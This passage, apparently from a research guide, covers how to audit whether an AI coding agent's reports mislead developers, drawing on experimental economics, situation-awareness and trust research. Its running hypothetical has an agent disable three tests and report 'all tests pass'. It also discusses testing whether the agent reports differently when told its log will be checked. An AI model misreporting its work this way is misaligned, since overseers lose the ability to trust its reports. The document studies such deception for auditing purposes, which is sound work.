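The question about the 40 tests draws the developer's attention to a possibility they had ignored and suggests that something is wrong. It can also lead them to reason further without new evidence ("Three tests were failing this morning. How did the agent fix them so fast?").

These effects tend to make a misled developer more accurate, but an early question can also have the opposite effect. A developer who has told an auditor 0.85 may feel committed to that answer and defend it when a colleague mentions the disabled tests. If the agent's report was honest, suspicion may lower a developer's belief from a justified 0.95 to 0.7. Leading questions can also create false memories. So the auditor can't assume that reactivity always makes an agent look better than it is.

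Paying observers for correct answers adds a more predictable bias, because it gives them a reason to read more carefully than usual. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one ordinary user in four opens the log and the average belief is about 0.71. If the promise of payment leads 60% of the observers in an audit to open the log, their average belief is 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.52. The auditors would report that 40% of people relied on the summary alone, when the real figure is 75%.

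The auditor can avoid this by mentioning the payment only after people have finished reading. The auditor can also reweight the answers using records of how many ordinary users open the log, which in this example recovers the 0.71. The reweighting assumes that people who open the log for money understand it as well as people who open it anyway.

Payment can also change the task itself. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) and *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) study mathematically when an experimenter can ask for beliefs without distorting people's choices. Questions about someone's confidence in their own choice show why this is difficult. Suppose a developer has to name the likeliest of three causes of a bug, then can win a prize under the binarized scoring rule for saying how likely that choice is to be right.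 The developer believes the causes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Naming the first and honestly reporting 0.5 wins with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, while naming the third and honestly reporting 0.1 wins with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91%. If only the confidence report is paid, the developer therefore has the best chance of winning by naming the cause they think least likely.

A question about a fixed statement, such as whether all 40 tests run, doesn't create this incentive, because the developer's choices can't change which statement the auditor scores. Being asked can still make the developer think about whether the statement is true.

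### Games in which asking changed play

Economists have tested for reactivity by comparing people who only play a game with people who play it and also say what they expect their partners to do. They often use the public goods game. In a typical version, four players each receive some tokens and decide how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each token in the pot returns half a token to each player. The players earn the most in total if they all contribute everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens.

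Rachel Croson, in *Thinking Like a Game Theorist* (2000), found that players who had to guess what the others would contribute gave less than players who made no guesses. Simon Gächter and Elke Renner, in *The Effects of (Incentivized) Belief Elicitation in Public Goods Experiments* (2010), compared players who made no guesses, players who made unpaid guesses and players who were paid for accurate ones. Payment made the guesses more accurate, but it also tended to raise contributions above those in both other groups.

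The two studies found opposite effects. One possible explanation is that thinking about the other players reminded Croson's participants that keeping their tokens paid best whatever the others did, while in the later study it encouraged people who like to match others' generosity. Neither study settles this. Auditors therefore have no standard correction to apply, and have to estimate the size and direction of reactivity from the audit's own data.

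Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, a draft of a paper published the following year, used a game in which one player had much more to gain than the other. Each pair played it 36 times:

| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row player chooses up | Row gets $3.80, column gets nothing | Row gets nothing, column gets $0.20 |
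| Row player chooses down | Row gets nothing, column gets $0.20 | Row gets $0.20, column gets nothing |

The row player is drawn to "up" because it offers a chance of winning $3.80. The column player wants to avoid paying that prize, and earns 20 cents by choosing "right" whenever the row player chooses "up".

In 40 pairs, players were not asked about their beliefs. In another 46, players guessed their partner's next move before each round, without payment. In the remaining 46, they gave their prediction as a probability from "0 in 10" to "10 in 10" and earned up to 10 cents a round under the quadratic scoring rule. Row players who answered the paid questions played significantly differently from row players who were not asked. The unpaid guesses had no significant effect on row players, and neither method had a significant effect on column players.

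To find out what had changed, Rutström and Wilcox inferred the row players' beliefs from what their partners had done so far. In the simplest version of their model, the inferred probability that the partner will choose left is a weighted share of past rounds in which the partner did so:

inferred belief = *L*ₜ / *N*ₜ,  where *L*ₜ = γ*L*ₜ₋₁ + *l*ₜ and *N*ₜ = γ*N*ₜ₋₁ + 1

Here *l*ₜ is 1 if the partner chose left in round *t* and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how quickly old rounds lose weight. If γ is 0.9 and the partner has played left, right, right, the inferred belief is 0.81 / 2.71 ≈ 0.30, ignoring what the player expected at the start. The model assumes people choose "up" more often when this belief makes "up" look more profitable. Rutström and Wilcox could estimate what the row players had expected before the first round by finding the starting beliefs that best fit their choices.

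| Row players | Inferred starting belief that the partner would choose left | Partners who chose left in round 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not asked | 0.89 | 40% |
| Unpaid guess | 0.62 | 22% |
| Paid probability | 0.45 | 35% |

Row players who weren't asked seem to have started very optimistic, and they took perhaps 20 rounds to become as accurate as the paid group was from the start. The 0.89 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.29, and it depends on the model being roughly right. But the difference in play also appears in simpler tests that don't use the model.

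This is the pattern to worry about in an audit, because the people who were asked questions had more realistic beliefs than the people they were supposed to represent. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the chance of $3.80 attracts players more or less automatically, and that the question makes them consider whether their partner will let them have it. If so, asking matters most when someone's first inclination conflicts with what they would conclude on reflection. A developer who badly wants the job finished may be in that position after reading "all tests pass".

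The unpaid guess seems like a safer way to ask, but the evidence that it affected play differently from the paid question was weak. It also asked for a simple prediction instead of a probability, so the experiment can't show whether any difference came from the lack of payment or the type of question.

Stated beliefs were no better than inferred ones at predicting what the row players would do. The best inferred beliefs came from a version of the model in which expectations also depend on the previous round's outcome, and they predicted choices significantly better than stated beliefs did. Stated beliefs varied more from round to round and were relatively good only at predicting when players would switch. By contrast, an earlier study by Nyarko and Schotter found that stated beliefs predicted play better and that asking had no effect. Rutström and Wilcox note that neither player in that study's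 game faced such a lopsided choice, and that the game was less suited to detecting a change in how people play.

Newer trials test whether asking can change moral choices. Hua (2025), in *Belief Elicitation as Behavioral Design*, registered experiments in which some people estimate how others behave before making their own decision, and some afterwards. In one game, people can choose not to find out how their decision affects someone else's payment. In another, they report a private die roll and can lie about it. Hua planned for at least 170 people in each of the two main groups of the first game and at least 150 per group in the second. The registry entry lists data collection as complete but gives no results, so these trials aren't yet evidence either way.

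### Questions about accuracy and what people share

Misinformation researchers have deliberately used questions to change people's behaviour. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) asked some participants to judge the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19. All participants then said which true and false headlines about the disease they would share. They generally preferred to share the true ones, and answering the accuracy question first nearly tripled that preference.

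People may not share what they say they would in a survey, but Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues found a similar, smaller effect on Twitter in *Shifting Attention to Accuracy Can Reduce Misinformation Online* (2021). They messaged 5,379 users who had shared links from Breitbart or Infowars, asking each to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. Afterwards, these users shared news from slightly higher-quality sources. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 participants and found that accuracy prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 10%, so the near-tripling is probably larger than the usual effect.

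Participants in these studies thought about accuracy only for a moment, on a different subject, and did not learn that any particular claim was false. An auditor who asks a developer about deleted files could therefore also make the developer more careful about tests. If the auditor planned to use the same people to estimate how often users pass on an agent's false claims, even a 10% reduction in that rate would matter.

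### Stopping pilots and controllers

Freeze probes interrupt people much more than a survey question does. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) reported two studies in which the interruptions did not affect performance. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies reached a similar conclusion. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that 11 studies in the meta-analysis looked for harm from SAGAT, a freeze-probe method, and none found any. Of 15 studies of SPAM, in which people answer questions while they keep working, six found that it harmed performance or increased workload.

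Eleven studies are too few to rule out occasional harm from freeze probes. If the probes caused detectable harm in a quarter of such studies, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of the 11 found any, so a somewhat lower rate of harm is compatible with the results. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes the evidence on intrusiveness as inconsistent. One of the reviews it covers warns that freezes may hurt performance and alter awareness, and another cites a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT. *Measuring Situation Awareness* still suggests SAGAT as current best practice, mainly because it has the most evidence of validity.

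SAGAT both pauses the task and blanks the display, so comparing it with SPAM can't show which of these matters. In *Evaluating probe techniques and a situated theory of situation awareness*, Chiappe, Morgan and colleagues (2016) varied the two separately in simulated air traffic control. Methods that paused the task interfered least with workload and performance. Blanking the radar display made people worse at answering questions about specific details, but not about the general situation. In a third experiment, with the display visible and the task running, people looked at the radar more when the questions were about specific or low-priority information. This fits the idea that controllers rely on the screen for such details instead of memorising them.

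For the coding agent, this supports pausing the work but raises a problem with hiding the log. A developer may not remember which tests the agent ran but still know where to look. If the log is hidden, the developer might guess wrong, and the auditor would count a false belief that could never have affected a decision. The auditor could ask first with the log hidden and then with it visible.

The reassuring results on freeze probes are also better evidence about the effect of the interruption than about the effect of the question. Pilots already monitor their altitude, so they learn little from a question about it, but a question about whether the agent left all 40 tests running may be the first sign a developer gets that something is missing. Comparing sessions with and without stops could also miss the effect of expecting questions, because participants who all know that stops are possible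 may be more alert in both kinds of session.

### Four groups instead of two

In a before-and-after audit, the early question may itself change the effect of the agent's report. In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a design that can detect this. It adds two groups who answer only at the end. The auditor assigns people to the four groups at random, and the numbers here are invented:

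| | Misleading report | Plain list of actions | Effect of the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked before and after | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Asked only after | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Effect of asking beforehand | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The first two columns of beliefs show answers given at the end. The early question lowered the final belief by 0.05 among the list's readers and by 0.20 among the report's readers. It therefore reduced the measured effect of the report by 0.15, from 0.55 to 0.40, and an auditor with only the first row would have reported the lower figure.

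If the question had lowered both groups' beliefs by the same amount, the effect of the report would have been unchanged, but the final beliefs would still have been too low to estimate how misled ordinary readers are. Evidence on pre-tests suggests that asking can shift scores without changing estimated effects. A meta-analysis by Willson and Putnam (1982) found that taking a pre-test raised later scores by about 0.22 standard deviations on average. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without repeated questions across six studies. The estimated effects tended to be the same, and repeated questions made them more precise.

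Those studies were survey experiments, mostly on political topics. They give good reason not to rule out before-and-after audits. But an auditor's question can point directly to what the agent concealed, which makes it riskier than asking someone's opinion of a policy.

The main drawback of Solomon's design is that it needs many people. With *n* people in each group and answers that vary with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the −0.15 is 2σ/√*n*, twice that of the report's average effect across all four groups. If σ is 0.3 and each group has 100 people, 2σ/√*n* is 0.06, so the auditor would probably notice a difference of 0.15 but could easily miss one of 0.05. It makes sense to run the full design once for a new set of questions, and then use the smaller design that the results support.

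### What the other remedies cost

Asking observers only once, after they finish the task, prevents the question from affecting what they believed or did during it. This works only if they don't expect the question, and in a small team it may surprise people only once. It also misses false beliefs that observers held when they approved a change but corrected before they were asked. Endsley's meta-analysis gives some idea of how much late questions miss. SAGAT detected expected differences in awareness in 85.5% of 152 comparisons, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. The others included studies that asked only at the end, but also studies that stopped the task too few times or combined all the scores, so late questions can't account for the whole gap.

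When the timing of a false belief matters, the auditor can instead ask different people at different moments, each only once, as Dragan and colleagues did with their video clips.

The auditor can test whether even a single question changes what people do by including a group who do the same work but are never asked anything. For this group, the auditor records only behaviour, such as whether they open the log and whether they approve the change. Suppose 80 out of 100 developers in this group approve it, compared with 60 out of 100 who answered a question during their review. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, so the question probably stopped some approvals, and the auditor should be wary of treating the questioned developers' later decisions as typical. However, behaviour doesn't reveal what the never-asked group believed, since someone may approve a change despite doubts because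 a deadline is close. The auditor also has to make sure that any general announcement of the study doesn't make this group more watchful.

Mixing the important question with decoys about file names, running time or code style hides the audit's purpose and makes it harder for observers to guess what the agent might have done wrong. But decoys take up observers' time, and a question on one subject can make people more careful about another, as happened with the accuracy prompts. Auditors can measure this effect on care by giving one group only decoys. Hua planned a similar control, in which people estimated an unrelated statistic about others. If the decoy group opens the log as rarely as the never-asked group, the decoys probably don't prompt checking, and any extra checking by people who got the real question comes from its content.

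Random timing stops people from preparing for a question, and it also provides a comparison group. At any moment, chance alone decides which developers have already answered and which haven't. If developers who answered ten minutes into a review open the log more often in the next five minutes than those still waiting for their question, the question is the likely cause. This comparison doesn't detect an effect of waiting for a question, because both groups are waiting at the start. Some questions will also come too early, before the developer has read the report, or too late, after the approval. The auditor can choose random times only from the period between those two points, but this makes the question easier to anticipate.

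## Whether people act on the beliefs they state

The belief that best explains what a person does, the *acted-on belief*, can differ from the one they state, even when they answer carefully and the question itself changes nothing. Suppose one developer tells the auditor that the coding agent's report is probably wrong but approves the change anyway, letting the disabled tests through. Another says they trust the agent completely but reruns every test. Going by their answers, the auditor would worry about the second developer rather than the first.

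### Belief as a way of acting

Some work on AI deception defines belief entirely by behaviour. Ward and colleagues proposed such a definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Starace and colleagues restate it under the name *acceptance*. A person believes a statement if they act as though they had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently if they had observed it to be false. The definition requires no claim about the minds of AI systems, but it also applies to people. A developer who approves the change after reading "all tests pass", and would have rejected it on seeing the three disabled tests, accepts the false statement that all 40 tests run.

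*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small game. One player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this decides whether to attack. The opponent earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. In the solution examined, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. So the opponent spares a weak signaller, but would have attacked had it observed that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the opponent then falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

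But the opponent is not certain that the signaller is strong. The signaller always defends, so a defence carries no information and the opponent's probability that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. Suppose the signaller still always defended, but attacking a weak signaller earned 10 points instead of 1. An attack would then be worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average and holding back only 0.9, so the opponent would attack. By the definition, the opponent would no longer believe that the signaller is strong, although the probability is still 0.9. Acceptance therefore depends on the stakes as well as the belief, and it doesn't show how firmly someone holds that belief.

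The definition also fails when no available action depends on the belief. Suppose a company reruns every test before each release, so its developers approve all changes without hesitation. They would approve this change whether or not they thought the tests had run. As Starace and colleagues note, behaviour cannot identify the belief in such cases. The developers may still believe something false and later repeat it to a customer, but until they do, only asking them can reveal it.

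A comparison group can show how many people's actions depend on the false belief. Suppose 90% of developers approve the change after the misleading report, and 40% of a randomly assigned comparison group approve it after an open report that mentions the disabled tests. Apart from chance differences between the groups, at least 50% of developers would approve after the first report but reject after the second. If the figures were 90% and 88%, the false belief would have made little difference to approvals, even if people held it firmly.

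### What skipping a check implies

When the auditor knows what each action costs, behaviour can also put limits on the acted-on belief. Suppose a user can check the agent's work for $5 and loses $50 if an error slips through. Write *p* for the probability the user gives to an error. Skipping the check costs $50 × *p* on average, while a check that finds every error costs $5. A *risk-neutral* user, who cares only about the average cost, skips the check when

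50*p* < 5,  that is, when *p* < 0.10

The developer who gave a probability of 0.85 that all 40 tests run should pay for the check, because with a 15% chance of an error, skipping it costs $7.50 on average, which is more than the check costs. If the developer skips it, they are acting as though the probability were above 0.90. The correct probability is 0 because not all the tests run, so the developer's answer understates how wrong the belief they act on is.

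This conclusion relies on the auditor having the costs right, and small changes to them move the limit a long way:

| What the auditor may have missed | A risk-neutral user skips the check if the chance of an error is below |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% |
| The check finds only half of all errors | 20% |
| The check also takes effort worth $5 to the user | 20% |
| The user's employer bears $40 of the $50 loss | 50% |

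Risk aversion matters less here. A user who has $100, and whose satisfaction grows with the square root of their money, would skip the check only if they thought the chance of an error was below about 8.6%. So the 10% limit still holds for cautious people, though someone who enjoys gambling might skip the check at a higher chance.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Schotter and Trevino cite Charles Manski's argument that players with very different beliefs and preferences can make the same offer, so an observer can't infer either from the offer alone. Likewise, a user who skips the check may trust the agent, or may not care about errors that someone else will have to fix.

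Even if the costs are right, a user who skips the check could be acting on any *p* from 0 to just under 10%. Skipping also doesn't show which errors the user had in mind, or whether they thought about errors at all. Randomly varying the price of the check across users narrows the range. If 60% of users buy the check at $2.50 and 35% buy it at $5, then about 25% are acting on a chance of error between 5% and 10%.

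### How often choices match stated beliefs

Economists can use games to test whether people's choices match their stated beliefs, because they set the payoffs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-player games with three options for each player. The players also said how likely their opponent was to choose each option. Researchers can use these answers to work out a player's *best response*, the option with the highest average payoff if the stated probabilities are right.

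Players chose the best response to their stated beliefs only 52% of the time, where choosing at random would give 33%. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker concluded that people saw the games differently when choosing than when stating beliefs, and that their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their choices. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gap. As Schotter and Trevino describe it, the statistical test allowed for random mistakes in both choices and stated beliefs, and for most of the games it still rejected the hypothesis that the same underlying beliefs produced both.

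Likewise, a developer may express doubt when a question makes them think about how the agent might have cut corners, but not think about this when routinely approving changes.

Other experiments have found a closer match between people's stated beliefs and their actions. In Rey-Biel (2009), *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, participants played ten simpler games with three options each and chose the best response to their stated beliefs 67.2% of the time. The rate was 75% in Nyarko and Schotter's game and 89% in Manski and Neri's, both of which had two options. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, found a rate of 68.4% in a task with four options.

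These rates aren't directly comparable, because a person choosing at random between two options would match half the time. Suppose that a share *s* of choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random. With *k* options, the matching rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, which can be solved for *s*:

| Experiment | Options | Choices that match the stated belief | Match expected by chance | Implied share *s* |
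| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 58% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |

The calculation is crude, since people who depart from their stated belief don't choose at random. But it suggests that stated beliefs guide a good deal of behaviour, though much remains unexplained. Some of the mismatches are deliberate. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Hyndman and colleagues in which some players chose against their current beliefs for several rounds to teach their partner what to expect. A developer who trusts the agent might likewise rerun the tests now and then to check whether that trust is justified.

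### Beliefs that change between the answer and the action

Wolff and Folli attribute much of the mismatch between stated beliefs and actions to uncertainty. In their example, you tell someone your football team has a 60% chance of winning and accept a bet on the match. On the way home, without having learned anything new, you remember that a top scorer is injured and lower your estimate to 33%. In their model, a person has a range of plausible probabilities in mind and draws one each time they need a belief, so the probability they act on can differ from the one they state.

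With two options, let ε be the chance that a single draw favours a different option from the one the person's average belief favours. The action and the answer agree if both draws favour the usual option or both favour the other:

chance of a match = (1 − ε)² + ε²

If ε is 0.15, they agree about 75% of the time, even though the person is honest and wants to win.

Wolff and Folli tested whether people act on the beliefs they state by having 55 people each make 24 choices among four labelled boxes. They won €7 if they picked a different box from the one a randomly selected participant had chosen in an earlier experiment, so their best response was the box they thought that participant was least likely to have chosen. Before choosing, they saw up to 360 earlier choices. Afterwards they stated a probability for each box, with a prize at stake under the binarized scoring rule.

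Seeing more of the earlier choices didn't make people more consistent overall. Consistency tended to rise when the evidence agreed with the belief they went on to state, and it fell when the evidence conflicted with that belief. The model predicts this, because evidence against a firm opinion can leave people less sure. Developers who have trusted an agent for months and then see one odd line in its log could become less sure in this way, and a single answer from them would then be a poor guide to what they do next.

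The clearest evidence comes from a second experiment, in which 58 people stated their beliefs twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information. Only five named the same box as least likely both times in all six rounds, and 30 changed their answer in at least half of the rounds. The researchers had told participants they were interested in whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged some changes. But that wouldn't explain why people whose choice had matched their first answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to repeat that answer.

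A third experiment asked people how certain they were of their stated probabilities. Those who were one standard deviation more certain than usual were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose consistently. The effect is small, and the main analysis excluded 30 of the 110 participants because at least half of their choices were the worst possible ones given their answers. So asking "How sure are you of that number?" takes little effort and is worth doing, but it won't identify most of the people whose actions will differ from their answers.

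This kind of uncertainty does leave a recognisable pattern. If people's beliefs fluctuate at random around the level at which they would change their action, mismatches should be about equally common in both directions. Suppose 100 developers face the $5 check and the $50 loss, so that they should skip the check if they think it more than 90% likely that all 40 tests run (the numbers are invented):

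| | Skipped the check | Paid for the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said more than 0.90 | 30 | 10 |
| Said 0.90 or less | 40 | 20 |

Ten developers acted with more doubt than they stated and 40 acted with less. Fluctuating beliefs can't explain this imbalance. Either the developers trust the agent more than they say, or the auditor underestimated how burdensome they find checking or overestimated how much they mind errors.

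### Households, investors and partisans

Stated beliefs predict choices better when the subject is familiar and the choice is simple. Schotter and Trevino describe a study by Armantier and colleagues in which Americans in an online survey said what inflation they expected over the next 12 months. After some unrelated tasks, they made ten choices between an investment whose return depended on inflation and one with a fixed return, which rose from $100 to $550 along the way. The point at which a person switched to the fixed return indicated the inflation rate they were acting on, and it correlated strongly with the rate they had stated. People who changed their forecast between two surveys also tended to change their choices, in the direction and by roughly the amount that economic theory predicts.

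The link is looser for real-life decisions. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, matched wealthy investors' survey answers with their investments. Investors who expected higher returns from shares held more of them, but the differences were small on average and larger among investors who were confident in their beliefs or paid more attention to their accounts. Changes in belief did little to predict when people would trade, but did predict what they bought or sold when they traded. An auditor who looks for a change in behaviour the day after a misleading report could therefore find nothing, because the developer has not yet had occasion to act on it.

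People sometimes state beliefs they do not hold. Democrats and Republicans in the United States give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting "don't know", sharply reduced these differences. Many people had apparently been giving answers that favored their party rather than answers they believed. Payment can also make people think harder, which may explain some of the reduction.

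A team that championed the coding agent has a similar reason to say that all is well. If its members put the probability of that at 0.95 when unpaid and 0.70 when paid for accuracy, the auditor shouldn't treat the whole 0.95 as a false belief that the agent induced. But the 0.95 can still do harm, because colleagues may believe it.

### Trust in an AI and reliance on it

Researchers who study how people use AI usually distinguish *trust*, an attitude, from *reliance*, a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends measuring reliance separately, case by case, partly because someone can trust a system for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

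In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) recorded both beliefs and choices on every trial. Their 240 participants worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, with a bonus for good performance. Each time, they could answer for themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and stated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

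People who expected the AI to be right were more likely to let it answer, and people who were confident in themselves were less likely to. In a statistical model that included both factors, raising the stated belief that the AI would be right by 50 points multiplied the odds of delegating by about e^(0.5 × 1.92) ≈ 2.6, which would take someone from delegating half the time to about 72% of the time. This connection is looser than it would be for a person who only wanted the bonus, who would delegate every time they thought the AI more likely to be right than themselves, and never otherwise. It may be even looser in ordinary use, since stating a belief just before each choice could make people want to act consistently with it.

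Stated beliefs also carried over between tasks. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a belief about 3 points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's accuracy on grammar gave no information about its accuracy on travel. Answers about how reliable the agent is in general may therefore reflect an impression formed on a different task, which is another reason to ask about specific statements.

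In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments on consistently wrong assistants, some students had four conversations with an advisor that always argued for the wrong answer, and learned the correct answer after each one. They later rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. Yet in the fifth conversation, 61% of them ended up agreeing with it.

The students had been very unsure about the fifth question, so about 40% might have switched anyway. They also gave the rating after learning the answer to that question, so it may not reflect what they thought during the conversation. They had no money at stake, and they "agreed" by choosing an answer on a screen, which is also a way of stating a belief. The experiment therefore shows a gap between what people said about the advisor and what they said about the question, which can arise because someone can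 distrust an advisor in general and still find a particular argument convincing.

Later experiments suggest that the gap also appears when students are sure of their answers. When students received no feedback, an advisor that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of them in the last conversation, and one that had always been right persuaded 90%. Yet they rated the wrong advisor as making errors more often (4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0). Another experiment used questions that students had answered correctly and with near certainty. With feedback, the wrong advisor talked only 21% of students out of the right answer, compared with 67% for the advisor with a perfect record. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students' ratings of the advisor were often more sensitive to its accuracy than their behaviour was. An auditor who asked only for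 ratings would conclude that observers had recognised the agent as unreliable, when many would still have accepted its next false claim.

Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that people don't always act on the beliefs they state. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who thought aloud and gave interviews were openly sceptical of AI but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts but avoided asking them because they were afraid of looking incompetent, a reason unrelated to who is more likely to be right. However, their reliance on AI was largely self-reported.

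*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more also agreed with it more, with a correlation of 0.425. But when people were grouped by the kind of explanation they saw, if any, the correlation within each group was negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. This could happen if the displays that raised trust also raised agreement, while among people who saw the same display, those who trusted the AI more agreed with it slightly less. The result therefore gives little support for using a person's trust rating to predict what that person will do.

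### When to record choices as well as answers

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of what users type to an AI show what people say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. With a coding agent, other records often show whether the developer opened the log, reran the tests or approved the change. Collecting this information takes little effort, so an audit should do it wherever developers consent. Setting up a choice with money at stake takes more effort, and is most useful when observers have a reason to misstate their beliefs, when the evidence they have seen is conflicting, or when the auditor has to decide whether a false belief is likely to do damage.

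The order matters, because asking people what they believe before they choose can prompt them to check something they otherwise would not have. If the auditor records the choice first, people who have just approved a change may claim more confidence to justify it. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that students' ratings of the advisor may have partly reflected how often they had followed its advice. Randomly assigning half the observers to each order would show how large these effects are.

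Observing people's choices can't replace asking what they believe, because a change in belief changes an action only if it makes a different action worthwhile. With a $5 check and a $50 loss, skipping the check is worthwhile only above a 0.90 probability that all 40 tests run. The agent's report raised the average belief from 0.30 to 0.85. If every reader were near their group's average, both groups would pay for the check, and an auditor who looked only at choices would miss that the report had badly misled people. The same thing may have happened in Google DeepMind's health studies, where beliefs differed between conditions but purchases of the supplement trial did not.

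An auditor who sets the stakes can avoid this by choosing them so that the belief needed to justify skipping the check falls between the beliefs expected in the two groups. If the check costs $20 instead of $5, a risk-neutral developer should skip it when they put the chance of an error below 40%, so their belief that all the tests run is above 0.60. Most of the report's readers would then skip the check, and most of the list's readers would pay for it.

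## When a measured false belief counts as deception

Suppose the audit of the coding agent finds that readers of "all tests pass" gave a probability of 0.85 that all 40 tests still run, while readers of an open report on the same work gave 0.05. The auditor can say that the first report induced a false belief. To say that the agent deceived its readers, the auditor also needs a standard for deception, of which there are at least four.

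| Standard | What observers' answers can establish | What else the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's behaviour caused a false belief | All of it, given the ground truth and a comparison group | Nothing |
| The false belief matters to a decision | That people hold the belief | Records of what people did, or of what was at stake |
| The agent could have foreseen the belief | That many readers draw the same conclusion | Evidence of what the agent had seen and could predict |
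| The agent intended the belief | Very little | Experiments on the agent |

The easiest standard to apply counts any false belief the AI induces as deception, but this would include a report that left readers wrong about the name of a temporary file. Requiring the belief to matter to a decision excludes such cases. *AI Deception* also requires the person to act on the false belief, to the AI system's benefit, but observers can't tell an auditor what counts as a benefit to a coding agent.

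If nearly every reader draws the same false conclusion, the agent could probably have predicted it. The auditor can also show the agent its own report and ask what a reader would conclude about the 40 tests. If the agent predicts the false conclusion, it was able to foresee the belief, though it may not have done so when writing. The company that runs the agent can foresee the problem as soon as it has read the first audit.

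### Evidence of intent

Showing that an AI intended to deceive requires evidence about the AI itself. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false report about insider trading. Denying a trade that the system made protects its gains, while confessing to one it didn't make gains it nothing. If the system favours only the false denial, the advantage of misleading people probably affects what it reports. Shkolnikov would also look at the scores a language model gives to possible next words, since random selection can produce a false statement even when the model scored the true one higher.

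An auditor could try something similar with the coding agent by running it many times on the same failing tests and telling it in half the runs that the reader will check the full log. If the agent mentions the disabled tests mainly in those runs, its reports depend on what the reader could find out. This would be fairly strong evidence of deception, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so the agent might be acting out "a developer under inspection" when told about the check.

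*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must privately keep track of the truth while misleading someone else. The log shows that the agent disabled the tests, but after a long session that record may no longer be in the model's context. Even clear evidence of intent would not establish where the strategy came from. Shkolnikov compares this to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote. If the agent's instructions tell it always to report success, the first thing to fix is the instructions.

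### Surveys in advertising law

Misleading-advertising law in the United States avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't require intent. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983), the Federal Trade Commission, calls a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct. The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including express claims and those about safety or cost. (The European Union's rules on manipulative AI also look for significant harm.)

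When an advertisement's meaning is in dispute, the parties can test it with a consumer survey, called a *copy test*. Leibowitz, in *In the Matter of Telebrands Corp., TV Savings, LLC, and Ajit Khubani*, the FTC's 2005 opinion on an electronic belt that made stomach muscles contract, describes one in detail. The company admitted that the belt did not make people thinner or more muscular, but denied that its advertisements had claimed this. Michael Mazis, a marketing expert, tested the most widely shown television advertisement:

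1. Interviewers in shopping malls recruited likely buyers and assigned them at random to see either the real advertisement or a control version, twice. The control left out a woman in a bikini, a man doing stomach exercises and all mention of rival belts. Mazis also added a line about "a relaxing massage".
2. Interviewers asked an open question about what the commercial said, showed or implied, followed by "Anything else?"
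3. They then read out eight statements and asked whether the commercial had made or implied each one. Three were decoys, about ulcers, nausea and blood pressure.
4. Mazis subtracted the share of "yes" answers in the control group from the share among people who saw the real advertisement.

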